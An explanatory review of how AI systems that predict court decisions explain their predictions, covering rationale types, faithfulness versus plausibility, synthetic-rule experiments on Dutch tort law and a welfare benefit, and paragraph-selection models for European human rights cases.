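# Explanations for AI predictions of court decisions, and how to test whether they are faithful

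## Three kinds of explanation and two meanings of "actual reasoning"

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from the text of a case. Researchers have worked on it since at least the 1960s, and the field grew quickly once courts began to publish their decisions online. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers published in the decade up to August 2023. Chinese courts were the most common subject, and at least 27 papers dealt with the European Court of Human Rights.

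Many of these programs also output a reason for the prediction, which researchers call a rationale. When people ask whether a rationale gives the "actual reasoning", they may mean the computation inside the program that produced the prediction or the legal reasoning the court used to justify its decision. These need separate tests because a rationale can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What goes in, what comes out, and who asks why

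In the usual set-up the program receives a written account of the facts and returns a label. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, give a general form for human rights cases. For each of K articles of law, the outcome is positive (the applicant claimed a breach and the judge found one), negative (the applicant claimed a breach and the judge found none) or null (nobody claimed one). The model gives each outcome $o_k$ a probability based on the facts $f$, and multiplies these to get the probability of the whole set of outcomes:

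$$p(o \mid f) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(o_k \mid f)$$

Nothing in that expression corresponds to a rule, a precedent or an argument. The model is a neural network with parameters fitted to past pairs of facts and outcomes. The labels differ from court to court. In *Vichara* (2026), a system for Indian appeals, the label is 1 if the court granted at least part of what the appellant wanted and 0 if it did not. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) classifies each claim in a Chinese civil suit as fully supported, partially supported or rejected.

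A prediction without an explanation is of limited use to a lawyer. Clients can sue over negligent advice, as Valvoda and Cotterell point out, so a lawyer has to be able to check what the advice is based on. Knowing how to reason towards a result also helps in drafting arguments. Litigants without a lawyer need reasons more urgently. Medvedeva and McBride argue that these litigants cannot make sense of a prediction without an explanation grounded in law, whereas a lawyer should be supplying that explanation anyway.

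Researchers disagree about whether judges should be users. Liu and colleagues suggest that predictions could serve judges as a reference and keep rulings consistent. Medvedeva and McBride do not want judges to use them for decisions, and add that if a program ever did decide cases, the losing side would need legal grounds that it could challenge. An auditor, who checks the program for errors or bias, wants to know whatever in the input moved the prediction, including things no court would accept as a reason. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) observes that a person refused bail mainly needs to know what options remain and what time limits apply.

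### One prediction, explained three ways

Take an invented case. M., a prisoner, complains to the Strasbourg court that staff read his letters to his doctor. The predictor receives these facts:

1. M. is serving a six-year sentence and has a heart condition.
2. He writes every month to Dr K., the specialist who treated him before his arrest.
3. For fourteen months staff opened and read the letters in both directions.
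4. Prison rules allow staff to open any letter except one to or from a lawyer.
5. The governor told M. that other prisoners had received drugs by post.
6. Staff had no ground to suspect M. or Dr K. of smuggling.

The program predicts a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence.

An extractive rationale is a selection from the case file. Here the program might mark paragraphs 3 and 6. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which an extractor scores every token (a word or piece of a word) by how strongly it influenced the predicted label, then keeps the top few per cent. Some systems instead have two parts, a selector that picks passages and a predictor that receives only those passages. Both methods give the reader real sentences from the file, but the reader must work out how they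 are linked and why paragraph 6 should matter in law. Valvoda and Cotterell object to the whole approach. They argue that no accepted legal theory explains how single words or sentences affect an outcome, and that lawyers in common law countries argue from whole past cases.

*Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) defines an abstractive rationale as one that consists of new sentences. For M., it might read: "Staff read a sick man's letters to his doctor for over a year, though they suspected neither of them. A general worry about drugs does not justify that, so the court will probably find a violation."

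*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates models that predict and then explain, models that explain and then predict from the explanation, and models that learn to produce both together. If the prediction comes first, the explanation can at best describe the computation behind it, because the model chose the label before writing the explanation.

A structured rationale is also text that the model writes, but it must follow set legal steps. The commonest scheme is IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), the order in which lawyers learn to set out an analysis. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) describes it as increasingly prevalent in legal benchmarks and prompts, and the template in *Vichara* has headings of this type. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MASLegalBench*, define the steps: the legal question that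 the facts raise, the legal principles that bear on it, an account of why each rule does or does not apply to these facts, and a direct answer that brings in no new rule or analysis. For M.:

- Issue: Did reading the letters breach M.'s right to respect for his correspondence?
- Rule: Under Article 8 a public authority may interfere with correspondence only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as preventing crime.
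- Application: Prison rules allowed staff to open the letters, and keeping drugs out is a proper aim. But staff suspected neither M. nor Dr K., and they read every letter for fourteen months, which went further than necessary.
- Conclusion: Violation of Article 8.

The fixed structure makes a missing step easy to spot. It also makes the text look like legal work, regardless of how the model reached its prediction.

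### The model's computation and the court's reasons

All of these explanations are sensible, but none of them establishes what made the program output "violation". Because this case is invented, we can stipulate the cause. Suppose the program learned from judgments in which many of the lawyers have the title "Dr", and the title led it to treat Dr K. as M.'s lawyer. In the training cases, the court nearly always found a violation when someone had read a prisoner's letters to his lawyer, so the program output "violation" here too.

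In this example, the court also found a violation, but for a different reason. The government had admitted in its written submissions that a scanner at the prison gate could detect drugs in a sealed envelope, so staff did not need to read anything.

A court's published reasons can also differ from whatever moved the judges. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the criticism that judgments merely put a judge's policy preferences into legal language, and *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) notes that legal theorists dispute whether judges reason by strict syllogism. Researchers can compare a model's rationale only with the published text. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, do so openly, using the section of the judgment headed as the court's assessment as their reference. They also exclude from grading the hidden text that a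 model generates before its answer, which they liken to the court's undisclosed deliberations.

Four terms distinguish these matters. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what produced the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating these two because many authors were conflating them. Agreement with the court is how far the rationale uses the facts and legal grounds that the court gave in its judgment. Factual grounding is whether the rationale's statements about the case are in the file that the model received. One simple check, which Raina and colleagues use, is to count how many of the paragraph references in a model's answer point to a real paragraph of the facts.

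A rationale can have any one of these properties without the others. The table assumes a reader who knows what M.'s case is about but has not reread the file.

| Rationale offered for "violation" | Faithful | Plausible | Agrees with the court | Grounded in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff read his letters to his lawyer." | yes | no | no | no |
| "Guards spread what they had read about his illness around the wing." | no | yes | no | no |
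| "Not necessary: scanner at the gate." | no | no | yes | no |
| "He has a heart condition and is serving six years." | no | no | no | yes |

The statement about the lawyer accurately describes the program's mistake, and any reader can see that it is false. The explanation about gossiping guards would persuade almost anyone that there was a violation, but the file doesn't mention gossiping guards. The scanner is the reason the court itself gave. It would confuse a reader who has never heard of a scanner, and it is missing from the six paragraphs because it came from the government's submissions. (A language model could still give this reason if the published judgment was in its training data.) The details about the heart condition and the prison sentence are true but irrelevant.

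Mixed cases are more common, and the free-text rationale for M. is one. It is convincing, everything in it is in the file, and it comes close to the court's view that the reading was unnecessary. But it is unfaithful, because the title "Dr" produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's reasoning. In M.'s case the harm would fall on a later prisoner. If that prisoner wrote to a physiotherapist who has no title, the program would predict no violation, and a lawyer who had read M.'s rationale would have had no reason to expect that.

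Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human-made answer keys, and the court's reasons are one. The argument is clearest when the prediction is wrong. If the court had found no violation, a faithful rationale would have had to reveal the confusion over "Dr", which appears nowhere in the judgment. Even when a model's rationales match the court's in case after case, this is only weak evidence that it uses the right facts, because a model can learn to write like a court while basing its labels on something else.

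Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and Sun cautions that each test carries its own assumptions. If an explanation marks passages in the input, researchers can delete them and see how far the model's confidence falls (comprehensiveness), or keep only those passages and see how well the prediction holds up (sufficiency). A free-text rationale doesn't mark passages to delete, so the natural test is to change the input and compare the new prediction with the rationale. If removing "Dr" flips the prediction but the rationale still mentions drugs and suspicion, the rationale was unfaithful. Because an explanation always simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg want such tests to report a degree of faithfulness for a given model, task or kind of input instead of a plain yes or no.

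### Facts written after the decision

In most datasets, the six paragraphs about M. would come from the judgment itself, so they may be less neutral than they look. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) describes the parts of a typical Swiss decision: an introduction naming the judges and parties, the facts, the considerations (the legal reasoning) and the rulings. Its dataset gives the predictor the facts but not the considerations. Court clerks estimated that the considerations take about 85 per cent of the drafting time and the facts about 10 per cent (in criminal cases, 50 per cent for the considerations and 45 for the facts). A program that needed the considerations could therefore make its prediction only after most of the drafting was done.

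But the court writes the facts too, and does so knowing how the case ends. Medvedeva and McBride describe how each side answers the other's account, witnesses change their testimony, and the court settles what remains in dispute, then records only the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, adds that knowing the outcome may lead the writer to drop facts that turned out not to matter and highlight those that did. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that their input consists of the facts "as the Court sees them after hearing both parties".

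Paragraph 6 shows the difficulty. A guard said that one of Dr K.'s envelopes had a suspicious stain, and M. said it was coffee. The court believed M. and recorded in its judgment that staff had no ground for suspicion. That sentence did not exist before the judgment, and including it in the input already answers much of the question of whether the reading was necessary.

This affects the four properties unequally. Suppose a better predictor is not misled by "Dr" and relies on paragraph 6. A rationale that marks paragraph 6 is then faithful, and a deletion test will confirm it, because faithfulness concerns only the model and the input it was given. If the judges also reasoned from the lack of suspicion, the rationale will agree with theirs, but much of that agreement will come from how the court drafted the text. A high agreement score on such data is therefore weak evidence that the model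 could have picked out the decisive fact from the guard's statement and M.'s denial.

Medvedeva and colleagues would call work on such texts classification of judgments and reserve the word forecasting for programs that use documents written before the decision. They think classification may still help to identify the factors that influence a court. Medvedeva and McBride see no value in it for anyone who wants to know how a pending case will end, and found that only 12 of the 171 papers they reviewed used suitable data.

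Such data are hard to get, though the Strasbourg court publishes summaries of some pending applications, often years before judgment, along with questions to the government. These summaries give the applicant's version of events, so a forecast based on them cannot take the state's reply into account.

### What IRAC leaves out

IRAC is a way of presenting an analysis. Linna and Linna (2025) use it to organise their paper, *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, but warn that it does not depict how judges decide. IRAC omits some features of legal argument. Legal rules have exceptions, and a rule that seems to apply can give way to a higher one. Each party also builds the version of law and fact that suits it, as T.Y.S.S., Ashley and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*. A single pass from issue to conclusion has no set place for the other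 side's best reply. One pass is also not always enough, since a constitutional judgment may decide several overlapping issues, which *Falkor-IRAC* treats as nested IRAC structures.

IRAC's larger omission is the finding of facts. Liu and colleagues describe a trial as two tasks, in which the judge first determines the facts from the evidence and then applies the law to them. IRAC covers only the second. In one of their Chinese cases, a landlord claimed unpaid rent from a restaurant, and the evidence conflicted on when the tenant had left. The tenant produced a closure application and a chat record giving the date as 31 May 2023, while the landlord said the tenant was still there on 7 July. The judge found that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July, and after that finding, little legal reasoning was needed to conclude that it owed the rent for June.

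Linna and Linna point out that IRAC has no letter for facts, although the issue cannot be identified without them. They add that facts and rules continue to affect each other during the case, since the rule may determine which evidence is relevant, and evidence heard at trial can change which rule applies. Jing and colleagues add facts and common sense to the four steps, reasoning that every step depends on the facts. But their benchmark takes the facts from the background section of a regulator's finished decision, so here too the evidence has already been weighed.

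An IRAC rationale written from the finished facts can leave out the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when a fact remains unproven. Suppose nobody had kept the stained envelope and the court could not tell whether M. or the guard was right. The court would still have to give judgment. M. would win the point if the court required the prison to prove its suspicion, and lose it if the court required him to disprove it. If M. won, the rationale would begin with "staff had no ground to suspect M.", and its reader would not learn that the burden of proof had decided the point.

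## Networks that predict well without learning the rule: Dutch tort law

We know what caused M.'s prediction only because M. is fictional. Experimenters can also make up their cases, by writing down a legal rule and generating every case from it. They then know the right outcome of each case and why it is right, and can check whether a network trained on the cases learned the rule. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) did this in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* for an imaginary welfare benefit and for a real piece of Dutch law. They call the learned rule the network's rationale, although their networks output only a number between 0 and 1 and give no explanations.

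### Ninety-nine per cent with two conditions missing

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, had invented the benefit. It covers pensioners' expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital, and a claimant must meet six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
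3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant's capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

Each case consisted of 12 relevant values, such as age and distance, and 52 irrelevant ones. Bench-Capon trained three small networks on 2,400 cases. In half of them, the claimant qualified. For each of the others, a program picked one condition for the claimant to fail and filled in the other values at random, producing 200 cases per condition. On 2,000 new cases of the same kind, the networks were between 98.75 and 99.25 per cent accurate.

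Bench-Capon then built cases that met every condition except possibly the first, and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and at 65 for men. In two of the three networks it stayed close to 1 at every age, which meant awarding the pensioner's benefit even to children. The distance condition made no difference to the output of any of the three.

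The high scores were possible because most unqualified claimants failed on several grounds at once. Bench-Capon estimated the score of a network that had learned four conditions and treated the other two as always met. Of the 1,200 unqualified claimants, 800 fail one of the four learned conditions by design. Each of the other 400 has roughly an even chance of failing any one of those four by accident, so the number who slip through is about

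$$400 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 25$$

Twenty-five errors in 2,400 cases is an accuracy of about 99 per cent.

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, running each version 50 times, and expanded the single-condition check into a full test set. Their patient-distance set has 40,000 cases that satisfy the other five conditions, so only distance and patient type decide the outcome. Networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases scored about 99 per cent on an ordinary test and 50 per cent on this one. Half of the cases in this set qualify, so a network that always predicted yes would also score 50 per cent.

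### Training on cases that fail for one reason

Bench-Capon's remedy was to change the training data so that every unqualified claimant failed on exactly one condition. A network that ignores a condition then gets all the cases that turn on it wrong, and training can correct the error. Steging and colleagues tried this too, with 2,400 cases and with 50,000. These are the accuracies, in per cent, that *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* reports for networks with one hidden layer (a layer of nodes between input and output):

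| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age and sex only | Patient and distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The network trained on the 2,400 single-failure cases learned the distance condition better than the one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. Training on the single-failure cases also lowered the score on the ordinary test, so a developer who used only that test to compare the two networks trained on small datasets would have kept the one that ignored distance. Bench-Capon writes that "the level of performance is no proof that the rationale is sound".

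The networks were large enough for the task. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit's conditions to age and distance and removed the irrelevant values, networks with the same hidden layers scored about 98 per cent or better on both.

Nobody can build the single-failure cases this remedy needs without already knowing the conditions. Bench-Capon thought that real claims might resemble such cases anyway, since people seldom claim a benefit they have no chance of getting, but he considered the argument inconclusive. Without the rule to compare against, an examiner who found four conditions in a network also could not tell that two were missing.

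### Sixteen cases without imputability

Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code determine when someone who wrongfully causes damage must repair it. Steging and colleagues reduced them to ten yes/no features:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{duty} \iff\ & \text{damage} \land \text{cause} \land (\text{fault} \lor \text{law} \lor \text{opinion}) \\
& \land \big(\text{unwritten} \lor ((\text{right} \lor \text{statute}) \land \lnot\,\text{justified})\big) \\
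& \land \lnot(\text{statute} \land \lnot\,\text{purpose})
\end{aligned}
$$

There must be damage, and the act must have caused it. The act must be imputable to the person, meaning that they are responsible for it through fault, by law or by common opinion. It must also be unlawful, either because it broke an unwritten standard of conduct or because it violated a right or a statutory duty without justification. If it violated a statutory duty, that duty must have been meant to prevent this damage.

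Ten yes/no features give 1,024 possible cases, and in 112 of them there is a duty to repair. Networks trained on 5,000 cases learned the rule perfectly or almost perfectly. But Steging and colleagues remark that anyone who has all the possible cases could use a lookup table instead, so they also trained networks on only 500 cases, half of them with a duty to repair. These networks scored 98 to 99 per cent on an ordinary test.

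The imputability test keeps only cases in which everything else required for a duty is present. There are 16 such combinations of the other seven features, and each can occur with any of the eight combinations of fault, law and opinion, which makes 128 cases. The answer is no only when all three grounds of imputability are absent, so 16 cases are negative and 112 positive. (The paper's text swaps the names of the imputability and unlawfulness conditions, but only this reading produces a set of 128.)

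A network that always answered yes would score 87.5 per cent here. The networks trained on 500 cases scored 91.2, 94.4 and 91.5 per cent, with one, two and three hidden layers respectively. An ordinary test can barely detect the problem, because a network that had learned everything except imputability would get only these 16 of the 912 possible negative cases wrong. On a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, that would lower its score by less than one percentage point.

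Steging and colleagues also report that the three-layer networks had a mean output of 0.875 on the negative cases, where the right output is 0. They read this as an error in 87.5 per cent of those cases, but a mean output is not an error rate, because any output above 0.5 normally counts as a yes. Sixteen outputs of 0.875 would all be errors, whereas fourteen outputs of 1 and two of 0 have the same mean but include only fourteen errors.

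The mean output on positive cases was 1, so the errors must all be among the 16 negative cases. An accuracy of 91.5 per cent on 128 cases means about 11 errors. The same calculation gives about 11 for the one-layer networks and 7 for the two-layer ones.

The figures are inconsistent, even allowing for the difference between the two measures. If 11 outputs are wrong and 5 are right, the mean output can be at most 0.84, with every wrong output at 1 and every right one at 0.5. The reported 0.875 therefore cannot be an average over the same 50 runs as the accuracy. It equals 14/16, and the matching figure for the unlawfulness test, 0.018, equals one error in that test's 56 negatives, so both may come from the yes/no answers of a single network. The accuracies are more reliable. On average, they imply errors on about two thirds of the negatives for the one-layer and three-layer networks and a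 little under half for the two-layer ones. The paper's conclusion that the networks "largely ignored" imputability is somewhat too strong for the two-layer design.

The result may be worse than it looks in another respect, because the networks may have been tested on positive cases they had trained on. According to the paper, each set of 500 training cases contained 35.35 per cent of the possible cases, or 362. That is the exact total if each set included all 112 positive cases, with repeats, and 250 different negative ones. If the sets were built this way, the perfect record on positives came entirely from cases in the training data. A typical set would also have contained four or five of the 16 critical negatives, leaving 11 or 12 new ones, and the average three-layer network made 11 errors.

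If such a network came with written explanations, the one for a driver who carelessly damaged a fence might read, "The driver must pay because the accident was his fault." That would be plausible, grounded in the facts and correct in law. But the network might output the same answer when the driver was not at fault and neither law nor common opinion imputed the accident to him, in which case the explanation would be unfaithful.

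### Moving towards real cases

These networks have at most a few dozen hidden nodes and do not process text. Someone has already answered the hard question of whether the driver was at fault, and the network receives that answer as a 1 or a 0.

*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) applied the method to a larger rule, the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention. In its model, made with legal experts, 32 yes/no factors determine five issues, and a violation requires all five. Networks trained on 5,000 generated cases scored 99.5 on an ordinary test, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On test sets that isolated one issue each, they scored 93.1 and 94.9 for the two most complex issues. Single-failure training raised these scores to 98.3 and 99.1, and this time it also slightly improved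 the ordinary score.

The 2023 experiment also measured how much each factor influenced the output, much as an extractive rationale would, and found that all 32 had some influence. Steging and colleagues warn that such scores can identify the factors a network uses but cannot guarantee that it combines them soundly. The cases were still tables of generated factors, because experts would have to annotate each real judgment by hand to find those factors.

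A language model can be given the rule in its prompt, so researchers can test whether it applies a rule rather than whether it learned one. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) uses generated puzzles in which a witness should be believed unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. In one, Alice says the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say Alice is lying, and Dan says Charlie is lying. Nobody says Bob is lying, so Bob should be believed and Alice should not.

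GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave the wrong answer. Its explanation mentioned Bob but based its conclusion on Dan's testimony alone. When the witnesses appeared in reverse order, it gave the right answer. Across the puzzles, the models often wrongly accepted the first witness's statement, an error similar to the welfare networks' tendency to treat conditions as met. The reasoning model o1-preview solved all 75 simple chains it received, in which each witness accuses the previous one. It made 22 errors on 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed.

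Newer models have trouble with longer chains of exceptions, though the trouble may not last. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with a requirement, an exception to it and an exception to the exception. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 scenarios under an invented law on spacecraft certification. On each of the other seven it failed all ten repeat attempts, always by refusing an applicant who qualified. A revised prompt cut the seven wrongful refusals to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals. By April most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed, so a test of a commercial model may be out of date within weeks. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, whose rule engine competes with these models, but their finding that the errors disappeared does little to support a case against the models'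 accuracy.

Researchers working with real case texts have no generating rule to check against. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, where texts written after the decision can contain clues to the outcome. They masked the clues and retrained their models, and the scores hardly fell. The models therefore did not need those clues, but they could still have been relying on other shortcuts, just as Bench-Capon's networks reached 99 per cent on four conditions. In their study of GPT-5.4, Raina and colleagues rank appropriate legal reasoning above predictive accuracy.

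Changing the case gives more direct evidence. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models judged a war crimes case closely based on a real one. The experiment separately varied the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. The models tended to follow the law and disregard sympathy, which made them resemble law students more than professional judges. The experiment tested only one legal factor in one case. For *JPO* (2026), lawyers edited one decisive fact in each of 500 Chinese criminal cases. This comes closer to testing a single condition, but the expected answer depends on the lawyers' judgement of what the court would have done.

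## Selecting paragraphs in European human rights cases

A developer can build the selection of passages into the predictor, rather than changing the case and observing whether the prediction changes. The selected passages then serve as the explanation. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach to law with a dataset of 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

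Their model predicts which articles of the Convention the applicant accused the state of breaching, not whether the court agreed. Chalkidis and colleagues chose this easier task because the facts alone usually show what an applicant will complain of, while the ruling depends heavily on earlier cases. The model's explanations can therefore only be about the complaint, not the ruling. In M.'s case, paragraph 3 (staff read his letters for fourteen months) is enough to predict a complaint under Article 8, but whether he wins depends more on paragraph 6 (staff had no ground for suspicion).

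### A yes or no for every paragraph

The facts of a case run to about 25 numbered paragraphs on average. The model handles them in five steps:

1. A small language model trained on legal texts turns each paragraph into a vector (a list of numbers), without looking at the other paragraphs.
2. Two further layers let the paragraphs exchange information, so that each vector also reflects its context.
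3. From each of these vectors the model computes two more, one for selecting and one for predicting, $P_i^K$.
4. The selection vector yields a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the mask value $z_i$ is 1 and the paragraph stays. Otherwise $z_i$ is 0.
5. The model multiplies each prediction vector by its mask value, which turns the rejected ones into zeros, and keeps the largest number in each position:

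$$D_M = \text{maxpool}\big([z_1 P_1^K, \dots, z_N P_N^K]\big)$$

From $D_M$ it computes a probability for each of 40 articles.

A yes/no mask is hard to train because a small change in a paragraph's score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so training gets no signal. When calculating corrections, Chalkidis and colleagues ignore the cut-off that turns scores into the mask and adjust the scores directly.

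Nothing so far stops the model from keeping everything. In development tests without a penalty on length, it kept 90 per cent of the paragraphs on average. The sparsity penalty therefore grows as the selected share moves away from a target $T$, which Chalkidis and colleagues set at 0.3, roughly the share of paragraphs that the court itself cites:

$$L_s = \left| T - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \right|$$

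A short selection may still miss the important paragraphs. The comprehensiveness penalty compares the prediction error from the selected paragraphs, $L_p$, with the error from the rejected ones, $L_p^c$:

$$L_g = \max(L_p - L_p^c + h,\ 0)$$

The penalty is zero once the error from the rejected paragraphs exceeds the error from the selected ones by at least the margin $h$. The margin is hard to set when some articles are much easier to predict than others, so Chalkidis and colleagues also tried comparing probabilities instead of errors. A third version pushes the vectors for the selected and rejected paragraphs apart.

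Beating the leftovers is a low bar. If three paragraphs matter and the model picks two of them, it will probably still predict better from those two than from the rest. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore added a singularity penalty, which compares the model's selection $Z$ with a random selection $Z^r$ of about the target size, drawn afresh each time:

$$L_r = \big(1 - \cos(Z^r, Z)\big)\cdot L_g(Z, Z^r)$$

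The first factor shrinks the penalty when the two selections overlap. The version that worked best uses probabilities inside $L_g$, and its total training loss is

$$L = L_p + \lambda_s L_s + \lambda_r (L_r + L_p^r)$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights. The last term, $L_p^r$, is the prediction error from the random selection. Without it the model could avoid the penalty by never learning to predict from random paragraphs at all.

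### Testing the selection by removing text

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure how far the model's confidence drops when it loses part of the text. Let $A^+$ be the articles that the applicant really invoked, and let $\hat{y}_a$ be the model's probability for article $a$ given the whole text $D$, the selected paragraphs $Z$ or the rejected paragraphs $Z^c$:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|A^+|}\sum_{a \in A^+}\big[\hat{y}_a(D) - \hat{y}_a(Z)\big]$$

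$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|A^+|}\sum_{a \in A^+}\big[\hat{y}_a(D) - \hat{y}_a(Z^c)\big]$$

A good selection has low sufficiency, since little confidence disappears with the rest of the text, and high comprehensiveness. (This test score shares its name with the training penalty but is a separate thing, and some later studies normalise both scores.)

Suppose a model reads all six paragraphs about M. and gives a complaint under Article 8 a probability of 0.90. Two possible selections might fare like this:

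| Selected paragraphs | Probability from these | Probability from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The first selection is better on both scores. But removing it lowers the probability only to 0.60, because paragraphs 2 and 4 also concern letters and the staff who may open them. When a file repeats information, comprehensiveness stays low even for paragraphs that the model relied on heavily.

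The results below are averages over five training runs. F1 combines the share of predicted articles that the applicant invoked with the share of invoked articles that the model predicted. A perfect score is 100.

| Penalties used in training | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from selected | F1 from rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity only | 0.063 | 0.181 | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| Sparsity and comprehensiveness (errors) | 0.069 | 0.171 | 68.1 | 59.0 |
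| Sparsity and comprehensiveness (vectors) | 0.043 | 0.156 | 69.8 | 59.6 |
| Sparsity and singularity | 0.040 | 0.204 | 70.5 | 55.9 |

The singularity model scores 72.8 on the whole text and only 2.3 points less when it keeps less than a third of the paragraphs. But it still scores 55.9 on the paragraphs it rejected, far above the 30.8 of a random classifier, so the explanation leaves out much of the information the model needs. Oddly, neither version of the comprehensiveness penalty in the table raised the comprehensiveness score more than sparsity alone did.

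Both scores use the articles that the applicant invoked, whatever the model predicted. If the model wrongly predicts a complaint about torture, the scores do not measure whether the selected paragraphs explain that mistake.

### What the mask lets through

This design does not guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the model predicts only from the vectors of the paragraphs it selected. In step 2, each paragraph's vector takes in information from the other paragraphs before the mask removes any of them. For example, the model could select paragraph 3 about M., which mentions only letters and staff, while the vector for that paragraph also carries the title "Dr" from paragraph 2. If that title produced the prediction, the reader would still see nothing about a doctor in the selected text.

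Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that some information probably leaks in this way. The leak also affects the tests if the masks act on vectors that have already been mixed, as in the formula for $D_M$. Sufficiency would then look better than it is, because the selected vectors carry some of the rejected text, and comprehensiveness may look worse, because the rejected vectors carry some of the selected text. So a sufficiency of 0.040 does not establish that the selected paragraphs would be enough by themselves. Testing this would require deleting the other paragraphs before running the model.

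Early experiments also included separate encoders for selecting and predicting, but the shared encoder was kept because its selections were closer to the paragraphs the court cited. This measures agreement with the court, so it can't show which design is more faithful. Separate encoders stop the leak from unselected paragraphs only if the predicting encoder reads nothing but the selected ones.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) had already proposed that stricter arrangement in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, and tested it on texts including film reviews, news and medical abstracts. One model scores the words by importance, an extractor keeps the highest-scoring ones, and a separate classifier trains and predicts on the extracted text alone. This guarantees that the reader sees all the text the classifier used. The guarantee doesn't cover the extractor, which has read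 the whole file and could still pick paragraph 3 because of the title in paragraph 2.

### Tuberculosis and higher courts

To judge whether the selected paragraphs made legal sense, Chalkidis and colleagues compared them with two reference sets. The first set contains the numbered paragraphs of the facts that the court cites when it gives its reasons ("See paragraphs 2 and 4"), which a simple text search can collect for every case. A lawyer with experience of the court created the second set by reading 50 test cases. For each case, he decided which of four articles (on life, torture, liberty and fair trial) the applicant should have invoked, then marked the paragraphs that clearly pointed to them.

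If the lawyer marked ten paragraphs, the score is the share of the model's ten most confident choices that he also marked. The singularity model averaged 53.6 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent for random selection. When scored on the court's references in the same cases instead, the model averaged 45.1 per cent and random selection 30.2 per cent.

The court's references can be collected without extra annotation, but they are a rough guide. They usually cover fewer paragraphs than the lawyer marked, and they include some that the court cited for technical reasons, such as a statement that a national court had rejected the applicant's allegations. A model trained to reproduce them matched the lawyer at 51.4 per cent, slightly below the singularity model, which was trained without them.

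Chalkidis and colleagues suggest using the references to rank competing systems anyway, because their variants rank in essentially the same order under both keys on the 50 cases. They also report that this order holds on the full test set of 1,000 cases, but in their own figures the sparsity-only model drops from second of the four variants to last, by a narrow margin. Fifty cases are too few to rank models whose scores vary by several points from one training run to the next.

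The best model chose rather different paragraphs from the lawyer but was nearly as good at naming the invoked articles. On the 50 cases, the model's F1 for this task was 87.6 and the lawyer's was 92.3.

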